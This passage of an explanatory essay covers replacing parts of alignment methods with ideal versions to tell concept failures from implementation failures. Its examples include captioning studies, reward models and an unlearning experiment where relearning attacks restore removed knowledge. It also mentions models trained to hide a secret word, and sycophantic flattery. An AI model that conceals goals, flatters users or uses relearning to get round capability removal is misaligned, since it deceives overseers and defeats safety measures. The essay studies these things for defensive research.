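# Replacing parts of an alignment method with ideal versions to find out why it failed

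## What it means to replace part of an alignment method with an ideal version

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. An alignment method is a procedure for achieving or checking this, such as training a model on human preferences or searching a trained model for concealed goals. Many methods give disappointing results when researchers first try them. The researchers then have to decide whether to improve the engineering or abandon the idea, and they can seldom decide this from the final score.

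To help with the decision, researchers can replace a part that the method has to learn or estimate with a perfect version, made from information they happen to have, and run the rest of the method unchanged. The rise in the score indicates how much the imperfect part was lowering it. Engineers have long used this technique on ordinary machine-learning systems, mostly to decide what to work on next, and the logic is easier to see there than in alignment research.

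### A chain of parts with one score at the end

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the most familiar alignment method, has at least four parts. People compare pairs of answers from a language model and mark the better one. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that scores how much people would like an answer. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model until its answers earn high scores. Then an overseer, either a person or another model, checks the result. Methods that examine a model's internal activity have a different middle step, which relies on features, the patterns in that activity that correspond to recognisable concepts.

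Suppose the finished model flatters its users. The people who compared the answers may have liked flattery, or they may have judged soundly but made too few comparisons to train an accurate reward model. The reward model may be fine, but the training algorithm may have produced mediocre behaviour. Or the overseer may have approved a model that a more attentive overseer would have stopped. A test that counts flattering answers gives the same number in each case, so it can't show which part failed.

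Often several parts contribute to a failure. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied a system that writes captions for photographs. A visual detector lists words for what is in the image, a language model writes candidate captions from those words without access to the image, and a reranker picks the best caption. One caption mentioned a blender that was not there. The detector had listed the word with a low score, the language model had built an implausible sentence around it, and the reranker had chosen that sentence despite the word's low score. Nobody could tell from the caption alone which of the three parts to repair.

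### Baseline, ceiling, floor and target

An *oracle component* is an ideal replacement for one learned part of a method, built from information the real method would not have. For example, if researchers write a scoring rule and hide it from the method, they can later use that rule in place of the learned reward model.

Replacing parts this way involves four scores. The *baseline* is the method's score with all its real parts. The *ceiling* is its score with one or more parts replaced by oracle components, called the *joint ceiling* when every replaceable part is replaced. The *floor* is its score with a random or uninformative part in place of the real one. The *target* is the score at which the method would count as working, and researchers have to set it beforehand.

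In an invented case, the target is 80, the baseline is 60, and the ceiling for the reward model is 85. A floor of 58 would mean that the learned reward model contributes almost nothing and the other parts produce nearly all of the score. A floor of 20 would mean that the learned reward model already contributes a great deal. The target is set in advance because a perfect part will usually raise the score at least a little, and without a target researchers might count that small gain as a success.

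The captioning study gives real figures for most of these terms. Nushi and colleagues paid crowdworkers to correct the output of each part on 1,000 images, fed the corrections back into the running system, and had other workers rate the resulting captions.

| Parts corrected | Satisfactory captions | Term |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | Baseline |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | Ceiling for the detector |
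| Language model | 59.3% | Ceiling for the language model |
| Reranker | 73.6% | Ceiling for the reranker |
| All three | 86.9% | Joint ceiling |

The system's designers had assumed that the detector was the part to improve, but the reranker turned out to matter more. The three separate gains add up to 27.5 points and the joint gain is 29.1, so the parts interact, but only mildly on average. In single cases, correcting one part can make the output worse. When workers removed the incorrect word "computer" from the detector's list for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the caption got worse because the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses and produced a sentence about a person.

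These ceilings are also rough. For the language model, workers only struck out captions that were clumsy or made no sense. That falls short of a perfect language model, so the 59.3% may understate what a much better one would achieve.

### How to assign a single error

You can't tell from an average over 1,000 images what went wrong with any one of them. The standard worked example of diagnosing errors on single images comes from *Machine Learning Yearning* (2018), a guide for engineers by the computer scientist Andrew Ng. The system in his example looks for Siamese cats in two steps. A cat detector finds a cat in the photograph and crops the image around it, then a breed classifier classifies the cropped cat as Siamese or not.

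Suppose the system misses a Siamese cat. If the detector cropped a pile of rocks, the classifier is not at fault, since a person shown only rocks would also answer no. If the crop shows the cat clearly, the classifier is at fault. It is harder to assign the error when the crop cuts off much of the cat but a skilled person could still recognise the breed from what remains. To settle such cases, Ng replaces the detector's output with a hand-drawn box and runs the classifier on the new crop. If the classifier still gets it wrong, he attributes the error to the classifier, and otherwise to the detector.

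Repeating this for every mistake in a test set gives each part's share of the errors. If the detector causes 90 of 100 mistakes, work should focus on the detector. The share can also be calculated from the ceiling and the system's original accuracy, as long as the perfect part never spoils a case that was right before. For example, if hand-drawn boxes raise a system's accuracy from 80% to 98%, the detector accounted for 18 of the 20 missing percentage points, which is also 90%.

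For a longer chain, in which part A feeds part B and B feeds part C, Ng's rule takes each mistake through three steps:

1. Make A's output perfect and run B and C on it. If the final answer is now right, attribute the error to A.
2. Otherwise make B's output perfect and run C on it. If the answer is now right, attribute the error to B.
3. Otherwise attribute the error to C.

The rule attributes a failure to the earliest part whose repair would have been enough to fix it. This does not show that the part was solely responsible. Given the poor crop, a better classifier would also have corrected the answer, but the rule still attributes the failure to the detector.

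The order of replacement also matters. Ng gives the example of a self-driving car in which one part detects cars, another detects pedestrians and a third plans the path. Neither detector feeds the other, so either can come first, and he acknowledges that swapping them may change the results slightly. The change can also be large. Suppose the car swerves badly because one detector missed a van, the other missed a child, and the planner needed to know about both. Repairing the first detector alone does not help. Ng's steps do not specify whether to keep that repair while testing the second detector. If the engineer undoes it, repairing the second detector does not help either, and the engineer wrongly blames the planner at step 3. If the engineer keeps it, the car improves at step 2, and the engineer blames whichever detector came second.

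Researchers who study teams of language-model agents have run into the same difficulty. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) defines a decisive error much as Ng would, as an agent's mistaken step whose correction turns the team's failure into success. If there are several, it picks the earliest. *DCFA* (2026) extends the definition to failures that no single correction can fix, where the decisive error is the one whose correction reduces the failure most. This method always identifies an error, but when two errors matter about equally, the choice between them means little.

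The example in Ng's book closest to an alignment method is a helicopter that learns to land with its engine off. Engineers write a reward function that scores each flight path, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm looks for a path with a high score. The landings are worse than a human pilot's. To find out why, Ng replaces the algorithm's path with the pilot's, which only has to be better, not perfect, and compares their rewards. If the pilot's path scores higher, the reward function ranks the two correctly and the algorithm has failed to find the better one. If it scores the same or lower, the reward function is wrong.

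In alignment, the first of these verdicts can mislead, because a reward function can rank the pilot's flight above the current one and still give its highest score to a third flight that nobody would want. A stronger algorithm would then find that third flight. The comparison shows only that the reward function ranks one pair of flights correctly.

### How the test differs from ablation

Machine-learning papers much more often report an ablation, in which researchers remove a part and see how much worse the system becomes. Ng's Stanford lecture slides, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, illustrate both tests with hypothetical numbers. A face-recognition system starts at 85% accuracy. Replacing the output of one part after another with the correct answer raises accuracy to 85.1% with perfect background removal, 91% once face detection is added, 95% once the eyes are added, and eventually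 100%. A spam filter starts at 99.9%. Removing its special features one after another lowers accuracy to 94%, with most of the loss coming when the email text parser is removed. Substituting correct answers explains the gap between the current system and a perfect one, while ablation explains how the current system improves on a much cruder one.

Ablation and an oracle component can lead to different conclusions about the same part. The text parser is plainly valuable, but it may already be as good as it can get, in which case a perfect parser would add nothing. Conversely, if removing a part of a failed alignment method makes no difference, the part may be useless, or it may be so badly learned that it contributes nothing, even though a well-learned version would have greatly improved the result. Researchers can tell these cases apart only by substituting an oracle component, and without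 one they would naturally drop the part in both. The floor, which uses a random version of the part, is more like ablation but often more practical, because many chains cannot run at all with a link missing, while almost any chain will run with a random one.

The last figure on the face-recognition slide has to be 100%, whatever the rest of the system does. The final part of that system is the classifier that names the face, so replacing its output with the truth replaces the system's answer with the right answer. An oracle component is informative only when at least one real component runs after it.

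### People as stand-ins for parts

Hand-drawn boxes are easy to make, but a perfect output is harder to get for other parts. One option is to have people do the part's job. Parikh and Zitnick (2011) did this in *Finding the Weakest Link in Person Detectors*, which studied a system that finds people in photographs. The system extracts low-level features such as edges, detects body parts, scores how plausible their arrangement is, and finally uses context and removes duplicate detections. Workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site did different sections of this process in the system's place. To replace the body-part detector, ten workers looked at each small patch of an image, in random order, and labelled it as a head, a torso, a leg or another body part, or as no part of a person.

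On the harder of two image collections, the fully automatic system had an average precision (a summary of detection accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.46. Using people instead of machines to detect parts raised this by as much as 0.24. Having people handle context and duplicates added as much as 0.15, and having them judge the spatial arrangement made no consistent difference. Parikh and Zitnick treat these gains as lower bounds because crowdworkers get distracted and make mistakes. A human replacement is therefore better than the part it replaces, but only sometimes ideal.

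*Human-Debugging of Machines*, a companion paper by Parikh and Zitnick, named the practice and required that the person receive the same information as the machine part. For example, if people are shown greyscale photographs to test how well they classify images from texture alone, they can also see which objects are present. The machine part never had that information, so any gain could come from it. This problem is *leakage*, which occurs when an oracle component passes on something that even a perfect version of the real part could not supply. Parikh and Zitnick avoided it by turning the machine's numbers into abstract patterns, but people's scores then depended on how the numbers were displayed. On one task, people scored 34% with coloured bars and 50% with a heat map of the same numbers.

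Human stand-ins pose another problem in alignment research, because many alignment methods are meant for tasks that people cannot judge well. Ng warns that some of his procedures do not apply where even people do a part's job badly. Researchers therefore tend to build situations in which they know the truth because they set it themselves. They write the reward function, train a model to have a particular secret, or give one judge a document that they withhold from another.

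### Substitutes and answer keys

Researchers can use a truth they have planted in this way as a *substitute*, which replaces part of the method, or as an *answer key*, which stays outside the method and is used to score its output. Ng's cat test uses both. He substitutes a hand-drawn box for the detector's output, then checks the classifier's answer against the label "Siamese". An experiment produces a ceiling only if it uses the truth as a substitute. If it uses the truth only for scoring, it measures a baseline, however artificial the setting.

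*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) is an example of the second kind, although its title could suggest that the tool is an ideal version. The models it tests include 20 language models that earlier researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever stating it. Karvonen and colleagues feed a model's activations, the numbers that make up its internal activity, into another language model and ask that one what the word is. It was right 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier technique that also looked inside the model. They used the true word only to grade the answers, so the 21% is the score of a real tool with no idealized parts. To use the true word as a substitute, researchers could give an auditor a correct description of the activations in place of the tool's reading, and see whether the auditor's conclusions about the model improved.

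An "activation oracle" is a trained model that answers questions about activations and is often wrong, so it is not an oracle component. It is called an oracle because it answers questions, as is an "oracle AI", an imagined system that only answers questions and never acts. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) uses both senses of "oracle". It points out that an activation oracle can match a hypothetical "true" oracle on some tests by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations and answering from that text, instead of reading the answer directly from the activations.

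## What follows when a method fails or succeeds with ideal parts

Suppose an alignment method has missed its target, and its developers run it again with an oracle component in place of every part they can replace. They now have a baseline B, a joint ceiling C and a target T, and the shortfall splits into two pieces:

T − B = (C − B) + (T − C)

Better execution can raise the score from the baseline B to at most the joint ceiling C, a gain of C − B. If the target T is above C, a gap of T − C remains even with perfect parts. With a target of 80, a baseline of 60 and a joint ceiling of 72, perfect parts would recover 12 of the 20 missing points, and training the parts better could not recover the other 8. If the joint ceiling were 85, T − C would be −5, and perfect parts would exceed the target by 5 points.

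| Order of the scores | What it supports |
|---|---|
| B < T ≤ C | Implementation failure: the idea can reach the target, but the real parts are too poor |
| B < C < T | Concept failure, though better parts could still add up to C − B |
| B = C < T | Concept failure, with nothing to gain from better parts |
| T ≤ B ≤ C | The method works, and C − B is room for improvement |
| C < B | Ideal parts make the method worse, so C is not a ceiling and supports neither verdict |

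### The reasoning behind each verdict

The argument for concept failure has three premises and a conclusion:

1. With every replaceable part ideal, the method scores C.
2. No parts that anyone could build would make it score higher than C.
3. C is below T.
4. Therefore no parts that anyone could build would bring the method up to T.

Developers can measure C and compare it with T, but they have to assume that C is an upper limit. This assumption can be false if the supposedly ideal parts contain mistakes, or if the rest of the method works worse with correct input than with the flawed input it normally receives.

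Implementation failure is easier to establish. If a method misses its target with real parts but reaches it with ideal ones, and nothing else changed between runs, the real parts caused the miss. Replacing one part can be enough to show this. If the method reaches its target with only a perfect reward model substituted, the developers don't need to idealise anything else. If it still misses, they can't yet tell whether the method itself or its implementation is at fault, because another real part may be lowering the score.

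If an oracle component makes careless errors, C falls and a sound idea can look hopeless. Leakage in an oracle component raises C, so a hopeless idea can seem to have failed only because it was badly executed.

Correctly diagnosing an implementation failure does not show that anyone can repair the method. It shows that the method would work with perfect parts, which nobody will ever have. Nushi and colleagues suggest also testing imperfect repairs, by feeding only some of the human corrections back into the system. Suppose that correcting half of a reward model's mistakes raises the score from 60 to 80. Ordinary engineering might correct that many. If the score instead stays near 60 until 95% of the mistakes are corrected, the developers are in much the same position as if the concept had failed, at least for now.

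The verdict also depends heavily on the target T. Nushi and colleagues set no target for their captioning system, which went from 57.8% at baseline to a joint ceiling of 86.9%. With the same measurements, the system is an implementation failure if a product needs 80% and a concept failure if it needs 95%. At 95%, perfecting the parts recovers 29.1 of the missing 37.2 points and leaves the system 8.1 points short.

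### The concept is whatever the test leaves unchanged

"Concept" in these arguments means everything that stayed the same between the two runs. In the captioning study, this included a 1,000-word vocabulary and a language model that does not receive the image as input. Nushi and colleagues mention that designers could give it the image, but they treat this as a change of architecture and did not test it. Another team might treat the missing image as a defect in the language model and fix it along with the other defects. That team could get a higher joint ceiling from the same system and reach the opposite conclusion.

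A design's failure with ideal parts also doesn't show that its purpose can't be achieved another way. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, point out that other entrants in the same captioning competition trained a single model instead of dividing the task into steps. If the three-step design had failed with ideal parts, that would have been no evidence about whether the single-model approach could work.

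A report that an alignment method's concept failed is hard to interpret unless it lists what the researchers held fixed. Suppose researchers replace a learned reward model with the true reward function, and the trained model still misbehaves. They have shown that the true reward function does not produce good behaviour when combined with the training algorithm and training situations they kept. Someone who considers the algorithm replaceable too could call the same result an implementation failure. In unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge from a trained model, researchers can supply a perfect model to imitate. The concept being tested is then that imitation removes the knowledge.

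### Theory failure and implementation failure in social programmes

People who evaluate social programmes have used a similar distinction since the 1960s, and they have also disagreed about how to draw it. Edward Suchman (1971), in *Readings in Evaluation Research*, described a programme as working in two steps. Its activities change some intermediate process, and that process brings about the desired effect. He called a failure of the first step programme failure and a failure of the second theory failure. For example, an obesity clinic might aim to prevent heart disease by getting patients to lose weight. It would be a programme failure if they lost no weight, and a theory failure if they lost weight but developed heart disease as often as before.

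Rogers (2007), in *Theory-Based Evaluation*, introduced a reprint of a 1997 chapter in which the evaluation researcher Carol Weiss credited Suchman with the distinction. Weiss was summarising an earlier book of his, but her summary defines the distinction differently. In her version, implementation failure means that staff did not carry out the intended activities, and theory failure means that the activities did not produce the desired effects. If a clinic runs every session as planned but its patients stay the same weight, Suchman's chain makes this a programme failure, while Weiss's definitions make it a theory failure. They differ because Suchman's "theory" covers only the link between weight and heart disease, whereas Weiss's covers everything that is supposed to happen once the sessions take place.

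Chatterjee, Olsen and Holland (1976), in *Evaluation Research*, objected to Suchman's version. They argued that if a programme does not change the process it was meant to change, that is already a reason to question the theory behind it. One of their cases is a county in Florida that set up a programme to coordinate services for patients leaving state mental hospitals. There, 71.9% of the patients received services from community agencies and 46.9% went back to hospital, compared with 91.7% and 38.5% in a similar county without such a programme.

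As Chatterjee and colleagues say, this is good evidence against the idea that a coordination programme gets services to patients. But the programme was also based on the idea that services help people stay out of hospital. The study could not test that, because patients in the programme received fewer services than the others.

Evaluators often run into this problem because they can rarely set the intermediate step themselves. For example, they can't make patients lose weight to see whether their hearts improve. Instead, they have to measure how much of the intended sequence actually happened. *Systematic evaluation of implementation fidelity of complex interventions* cites a study of a programme for ex-offenders in which only one participant in twenty received the programme as described, so the participants' outcomes were not evidence about that programme.

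Machine-learning researchers can use an oracle component to set the intermediate step directly to its ideal value, so they can test the later steps even when the earlier ones do not work. The clinic cannot do this, because it has no way to make its patients thinner overnight.

In an ideal-part experiment, it is worth deciding whether the oracle components are good enough before seeing the joint ceiling. Otherwise, a researcher who likes the idea can always blame a missed target on some flaw in the ideal parts. Evaluators took a similar precaution in the 3D trial, which tested a new way for general practices to care for patients with several long-term conditions. The trial's process evaluation, *Can implementation failure or intervention failure explain the result*, was meant to separate the two kinds of failure if the trial found no benefit. Before they knew the trial's result, the researchers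 analysed how well practices had delivered the care.

Weiss also separates a programme's activities from the mechanism that makes them work. If pregnancies fall after a programme of contraceptive counselling, the women may have learned something from the counsellors. But the programme's existence may instead have weakened a taboo against family planning, in which case the content of the counselling hardly mattered. Similarly, a method may reach its target with a perfect reward model for a reason its designers did not have in mind. A run with a random reward model helps check for this, because if the score rises almost as much with random rewards, the accuracy of the perfect model's rewards can't explain much of the gain.

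### Good parts and a poor whole

Ng diagnoses a flawed design without replacing any parts. He compares each part of a self-driving car with a person given the same input. The detectors find cars and pedestrians about as well as a person looking at the camera images, and the planner chooses a path about as well as a person who sees only the detectors' output. But the car as a whole drives much worse than a person who can see the camera images. Ng concludes that the design is flawed and that the planner's input lacks something a driver needs, such as the position of the lane markings. He would add a part that detects them. Giving the planner the raw camera image would also supply this information, but it would make the planner's task much harder to learn.

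The reasoning works because it compares human planners under two conditions. People plan well with the camera images, but no better than the machine with only the detectors' output. Their planning skill is the same in both conditions, so the detectors' output must be missing something they need to plan well.

Good parts can make a poor whole even when no information is missing. Kästner and colleagues give the example of two plugins for a blog. One turns the characters ":]" into a smiley, and the other replaces the tag "[:weather:]" with a weather report. If the smiley plugin runs first, it converts the end of the weather tag into a smiley, and the weather plugin no longer recognises the tag. Both plugins work correctly when tested alone, and the original post contained everything they needed, so the fault is in the order in which they run. An engineer would be right to conclude that the design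 is flawed in this case too, but would not find any missing information by following Ng's advice to look for it.

Ng's test needs people who can do each part's job and people who can do the whole job, so his warning about tasks that even people do badly applies here too. Suppose an overseer has to judge whether a very long proof contains a subtle error. If a model and a mathematician are equally bad at this, the model's "human-level" performance doesn't show that it is good enough for the job. If the system fails, the cause could be a weak overseer or a flawed design, and there is no competent human to compare the overseer with.

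### The captions that stayed bad

In the captioning study, 131 of the 1,000 images still had unsatisfactory captions after all three parts were corrected. These remaining failures are hard to interpret because the corrections were imperfect. If they had been perfect, all 131 failures could be attributed to the design.

The detector's vocabulary contains only the 1,000 most common words in the training captions, and "guitar" is not among them. For one photograph, this omission prevented a satisfactory caption no matter what the workers corrected.

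Other captions stayed bad because the workers' corrections did not make the components perfect. For one image, the detector had correctly listed "horse" from the start, but none of the language model's sentences described the scene because the model assigned it too low a probability. A perfect language model would have written a sentence that did, but the workers could only remove sentences. Similarly, workers correcting the reranker saw only its top ten of the language model's 500 candidate captions, so they could not choose a good caption ranked eleventh.

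That limit was also useful because the reranker is the last part of the system. The workers had only ten captions to choose from, so their score still depended on what the earlier parts had produced.

The reranker results give some idea of how imperfect the corrections were. Nushi and colleagues report that the ten captions included a satisfactory one for 80.8% of the images, so a perfect choice among them should have produced about that score. The workers' majority vote produced 73.6%. The earlier parts can't explain the 7.2-point gap, since they had already supplied the captions. Either the vote picked the wrong caption in those cases, or the workers who rated the results were stricter than those who chose the captions. Only the reranker was corrected in that run, so one can't simply subtract the gap from the 13.1 points. But it is more than half as large, so it would be unwise to treat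 the whole 13.1 points as a limit of the design.

Nushi and colleagues do not divide the 131 images by cause, so the design's share could be anywhere from a few images to most of them. Researchers could narrow this down by applying Ng's comparison to one image at a time. For each of the 131, they could give a skilled writer only what the language model gets, the corrected list of words without the image, and ask for several captions. If raters find one of the captions satisfactory, the design left room for a good caption and the failure came from the correction of the language model. If raters reject all the captions, the list probably contains too little information, which is a fault in the design.

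### Why a correct part can make the result worse

The captioning study contains a small example of the order C < B, which looks paradoxical. The detector lists objects and activities, and Nushi and colleagues had workers correct them separately and together. Raters also rated how well the captions were written, from 1 to 5.

| Corrected in the detector's list | Satisfactory captions | Language rating |
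|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% | 4.51 |
| Objects | 69.1% | 4.51 |
| Activities | 57.1% | 4.43 |
| Objects and activities | 68.0% | 4.43 |

Correcting only the activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions. Correcting only the objects gave a higher share than the 68.0% reached by correcting everything, so 68.0% is not the most that a better detector could achieve.

These differences are small. In a sample of 1,000 images, the loss of 0.7 points is seven images, and the 1.1-point gap between correcting only the objects and correcting both is eleven. A share of this size has a standard error of about 1.5 points, although the comparison is somewhat more precise because it uses the same images each time. The language ratings are more convincing, because they fall whenever workers correct the activities and barely move when workers correct only the objects. An automatic score that compares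 captions with ones written by people also fell, from 0.974 to 0.948, when workers corrected only the activities.

Nushi and colleagues attribute the fall to the language model's limits. Even with a correct list of activities, it may be unable to build a sensible sentence around them, and it produces captions such as "A woman holding an office". The earlier example of the teddy bear with glasses is similar. Kästner and colleagues point out that the correction there removed the incorrect word "computer" but also raised the detector's confidence in "glasses" from 0.63 to 1.0. They suggest that this increase put more weight on the word that the language model had difficulty fitting in.

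They also offer a more general reason, which is that models can learn to compensate for common mistakes in their input. The language model does not need an accurate word list. Inventing an object to make a caption plausible is reasonable when some of the listed objects are wrong anyway, but it does harm when the list is right.

Kästner and colleagues contrast this with software that calculates taxes. Each part of the program has a specification that defines the correct output for any input. If one part miscalculates a person's income, correcting it may expose a mistake in another part, but it can't make the whole program less correct. Learned parts have no such specification. A photograph has no single correct list of words, so it is not always clear what an ideal detector would produce.

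If ideal parts lower the score, researchers can retrain the later parts on the ideal output and measure C again. Retraining removes the mismatch but changes what C measures. With the later parts frozen, C indicates how a better detector would affect the current system, which is more useful for deciding what to repair next. After retraining, C is closer to what the design could achieve, which makes it a better test of the concept.

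### Faults that two parts share

If parts did not affect one another, the gains from perfecting each one separately would add up to the gain from perfecting them all together. In the captioning study, the separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 points gained by perfecting all the parts together.

These results support little more than the conclusion that the gains in this system roughly add up. The extra 1.6 points in the share of satisfactory captions might suggest that the repairs help one another, but that share depends on counting a rating of 4 or 5 as satisfactory and a 3 as unsatisfactory. On the average of the same ratings, the joint gain is 0.75, less than the single gains' total of 0.83.

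In other systems, the gains from replacing each part separately might not add up to the gain from replacing them together. Imagine an alignment method in which a tool labels the features inside a model and an overseer is supposed to use the labels to decide whether the model is safe. Many of the labels are wrong, and the overseer has learned to ignore them. The method scores 60. With perfect labels it still scores 60, because the overseer does not read them. With a perfectly attentive overseer it also scores 60, because the overseer trusts labels that are wrong. With both it scores 85. Someone who tested the parts one at a time would conclude that neither was worth improving.

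The strength of the interaction between two parts is the gain from repairing both, minus the gains from repairing each alone. Here it is 25 − 0 − 0 = 25, so the interaction accounts for the whole improvement. The interaction can also be negative. If each repair alone had raised the score to 85 and both together had done no better, it would be 25 − 25 − 25 = −25.

Nushi and colleagues describe shared faults and say that designers need to try combinations of corrections to detect them. They think their own system has one, because weaknesses in the language model suppress improvements to the detector, and they recommend improving the two together. This is plausible, given what happened when workers corrected the activities. But they report no score for correcting the detector and language model together, or any other pair, so the size of the effect is unknown.

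Many small faults can go unnoticed in the same way. In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory*, Weiss breaks a job-training programme for young people into 15 small assumptions, including that they hear about it, attend regularly, learn the skills, find employers who will hire them and stay in the job. She notes that even in the best cases such programmes raise employment by perhaps 5 to 10 percent. As a rough illustration, suppose that each assumption holds for 90% of the people who get that far. Only about 21% would make it through all 15. If any one assumption held for everyone, this would rise to about 23%, a gain that might look too small to bother with. If all 15 did, it would rise to 100%. That joint gain of about 79 percentage points is more than twice the sum of the 15 single gains, which is about 34.

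### Order and the cost of testing combinations

Replacing the parts one at a time and keeping each replacement does reveal a shared fault. But the whole gain is credited to whichever part is replaced second, as with the self-driving car's two detectors. When either repair alone would be enough, the credit goes to whichever part is replaced first. Averaging each part's credit over every possible order removes this arbitrariness and gives the labels and the overseer 12.5 points each, which game theorists call their Shapley values. These values don't show which part to repair, though, because repairing only one here would achieve nothing.

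The average also requires a score for every combination of real and ideal parts, and a system with *k* parts has 2<sup>k</sup> combinations. The captioning system has three parts and therefore eight combinations. Nushi and colleagues report five of them: no parts corrected, each part corrected alone, and all three corrected. The test with all three corrected cost them up to $1,850, including $250 for ratings. Testing the three missing combinations, each with two parts corrected, would have cost about $1,250 more at their prices, assuming they reused the corrections they had already bought. That covers three rounds of rating and two of reranking, at $250 a round.

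That would have been affordable, but the number of combinations doubles with each new part. Kästner and colleagues mention Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system, which combines 18 models and so has 262,144 combinations. At $250 each, the ratings alone would cost more than $65 million. Testing only pairs would take 153 runs. Kästner and colleagues say engineers who work with ordinary software often limit themselves to pairs too, although they usually inspect the pairs by hand.

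Researchers need only two runs, the baseline and the joint ceiling, to find out whether the concept failed. The other combinations matter only for finding out which parts to improve, and many cases can be settled with fewer runs. After measuring the joint ceiling, researchers can put the real parts back one at a time. In the example of the labels and the overseer, restoring either real part drops the score from 85 to 60, so both parts need to be improved. Researchers can also start from the baseline and perfect one part at a time, which shows when improving either part is enough. Doing both takes 2*k* + 2 runs for *k* parts, or 38 for a system the size of Apollo.

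Even this misses some faults. Suppose that repairing A and B together would fix a system, and so would repairing C and D together. Making only one part ideal then doesn't fix the system. If all four are ideal, putting back one real part doesn't break it, because the other pair is still ideal. Each part therefore looks irrelevant in these tests, even though making all four ideal fixes the system.

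## Unlearning with a perfect training target

In unlearning, a developer tries to remove a capability or some knowledge, such as how to make pathogens, from a trained model without training a new one. The developer usually starts with two collections of text. The *forget set* contains examples of what the model should lose, and the *retain set* contains examples of what it should keep.

Most methods then fine-tune the model (train it a little further) until its outputs on the forget set change. One common method, Gradient Difference, makes the model worse at predicting the forget set while keeping it good at predicting the retain set. Another, Maximum Entropy (MaxEnt), trains the model to assign equal probability to every possible next word on text from the forget set.

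A model can appear to have forgotten a subject and still relearn it quickly. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) tested five widely used unlearning methods, each of which reduced a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on the forget set to 0%. But when the models were then fine-tuned on 10% or 30% of the forget set, they also recovered some of the rest. This kind of fine-tuning is called a *relearning attack*, and anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can carry one out.

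### The missing target

One possible explanation is that the fine-tuning trains the model toward the wrong outputs. The right outputs are those of a *clean model*, which has the same design and training as the original except that its data never included the unwanted material. Developers don't have a clean model, so they raise the original's error on the forget set without knowing how high it should go. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) calls this the missing targets problem. The right error differs from one example to the next, so whenever the fine-tuning stops, the error is too high on some examples and too low on others.

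The two methods can stop at very different levels of error. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used both to make a small model forget Korean. Gradient Difference raised the model's prediction error on Korean text from 3.5 to between 31 and 35, depending on the settings, and MaxEnt raised it to between 11 and 12.

If unlearning failed only because the right training targets were missing, fine-tuning on those targets would remove the capability. In an experiment, researchers can get the targets by training a clean model and using its outputs, which serve as the oracle component.

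### Matching a clean model

Lee and colleagues ran this test in two settings. In the language setting, the model had to keep English and forget Korean. The original model had 100 million parameters and trained on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of each language. The clean model had the same architecture and trained only on the billion English tokens.

The arithmetic setting used models with 300 million parameters. They had to keep addition and subtraction but forget multiplication and division, which appeared as equations and as short word problems about marbles or cookies. The clean model trained on extra English text instead of multiplication and division.

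The researchers then trained the original model to copy the clean model's outputs on both the retain and the forget material. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities:

D = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

Here p(x) is the probability that the clean model assigns to token x, q(x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to it, and the sum runs over all tokens. D is zero only when the two models assign identical probabilities. In both settings D fell almost to zero, so on this measure the matched model behaved like one that had never been trained on the forget set.

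Finally, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the matched model and the clean model on the forget set for 500 steps. In the language setting, this used about 8 million tokens of Korean, less than 1% of what the original model had trained on. They repeated the attack at ten learning rates, which control how far each step moves the weights, because a single rate might have favored one model over the other. Every five steps, they recorded the best result the attacker could have had.

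The matched model relearned much faster than the clean one in both settings and at every learning rate. Lee and colleagues present this as learning curves and don't give a single figure for the difference in speed. The attack was severe, and Lee has since said that even the clean model reached about 50% on the arithmetic test.

In effect, the method had to produce a model that relearned no faster than the clean model, and it failed even with perfect outputs to copy. This is a concept failure for any method that fine-tunes the original model to imitate a clean one, so better estimates of the clean outputs would not fix such a method.

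A clean model's outputs are ideal as behaviour, but training on some other, stranger set of outputs might leave the weights harder to retrain. Lee and colleagues conclude only that training on outputs is "likely insufficient".

### A second student with random weights

In a second arm of the experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a network with random weights on the same outputs, with the same data and settings. This showed that a model's outputs do contain enough information to make another model clean, so a lack of information can't explain the first result.

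| Model | Starting weights | What it learned from | Speed of relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | Random | Text without the unwanted material | Slow |
| First student | The original model's | The clean model's outputs | Fast |
| Second student | Random | The clean model's outputs | About as slow as the clean model |

The second student also learned to match the clean model's outputs, and it relearned at nearly the same speed as the clean model. The outputs and the training procedure were therefore good enough. The two students differed only in their starting weights, so the first student's failure must have come from starting with the old weights.

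Random parts normally give a lower bound on performance, because they contain no learned information. In unlearning, however, random weights are the ideal starting point, because they contain no Korean. The second arm therefore has two ideal parts, the clean outputs and the random starting weights. It reaches the target, which the method missed when only the outputs were ideal.

The first student might instead have learned Korean quickly because it had trained for longer in total than the other two models, making it a better language model that would learn any language faster. The clean model is partial evidence against this. It already knew English when the attack began and still learned Korean slowly, so general knowledge of language was not enough. A stricter check would attack all three models with a third language that none of them had seen. If the first student learned that language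 no faster than the others, the old weights must have held something specific to Korean.

In a later personal post, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee attributes the result to how networks store what they learn. He argues that fine-tuning can't delete a capability as if it were a separate module, because the same weights support many behaviours at once. Fine-tuning learns to suppress the behaviour but leaves most of the underlying structure in place, so a relearning attack only has to reconnect that structure to the outputs. He says experiments consistently support this account of relearning, but he has no formal argument for why it must be true. He also suspects that no method that takes little compute will ever remove a capability robustly.

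The experiment compares only the two extremes, keeping all of the old weights and keeping none of them, so it does not support so broad a suspicion. A method that found and damaged only the weights that matter for Korean would fall between these extremes, and the experiment did not test one.

### From the diagnosis to a method

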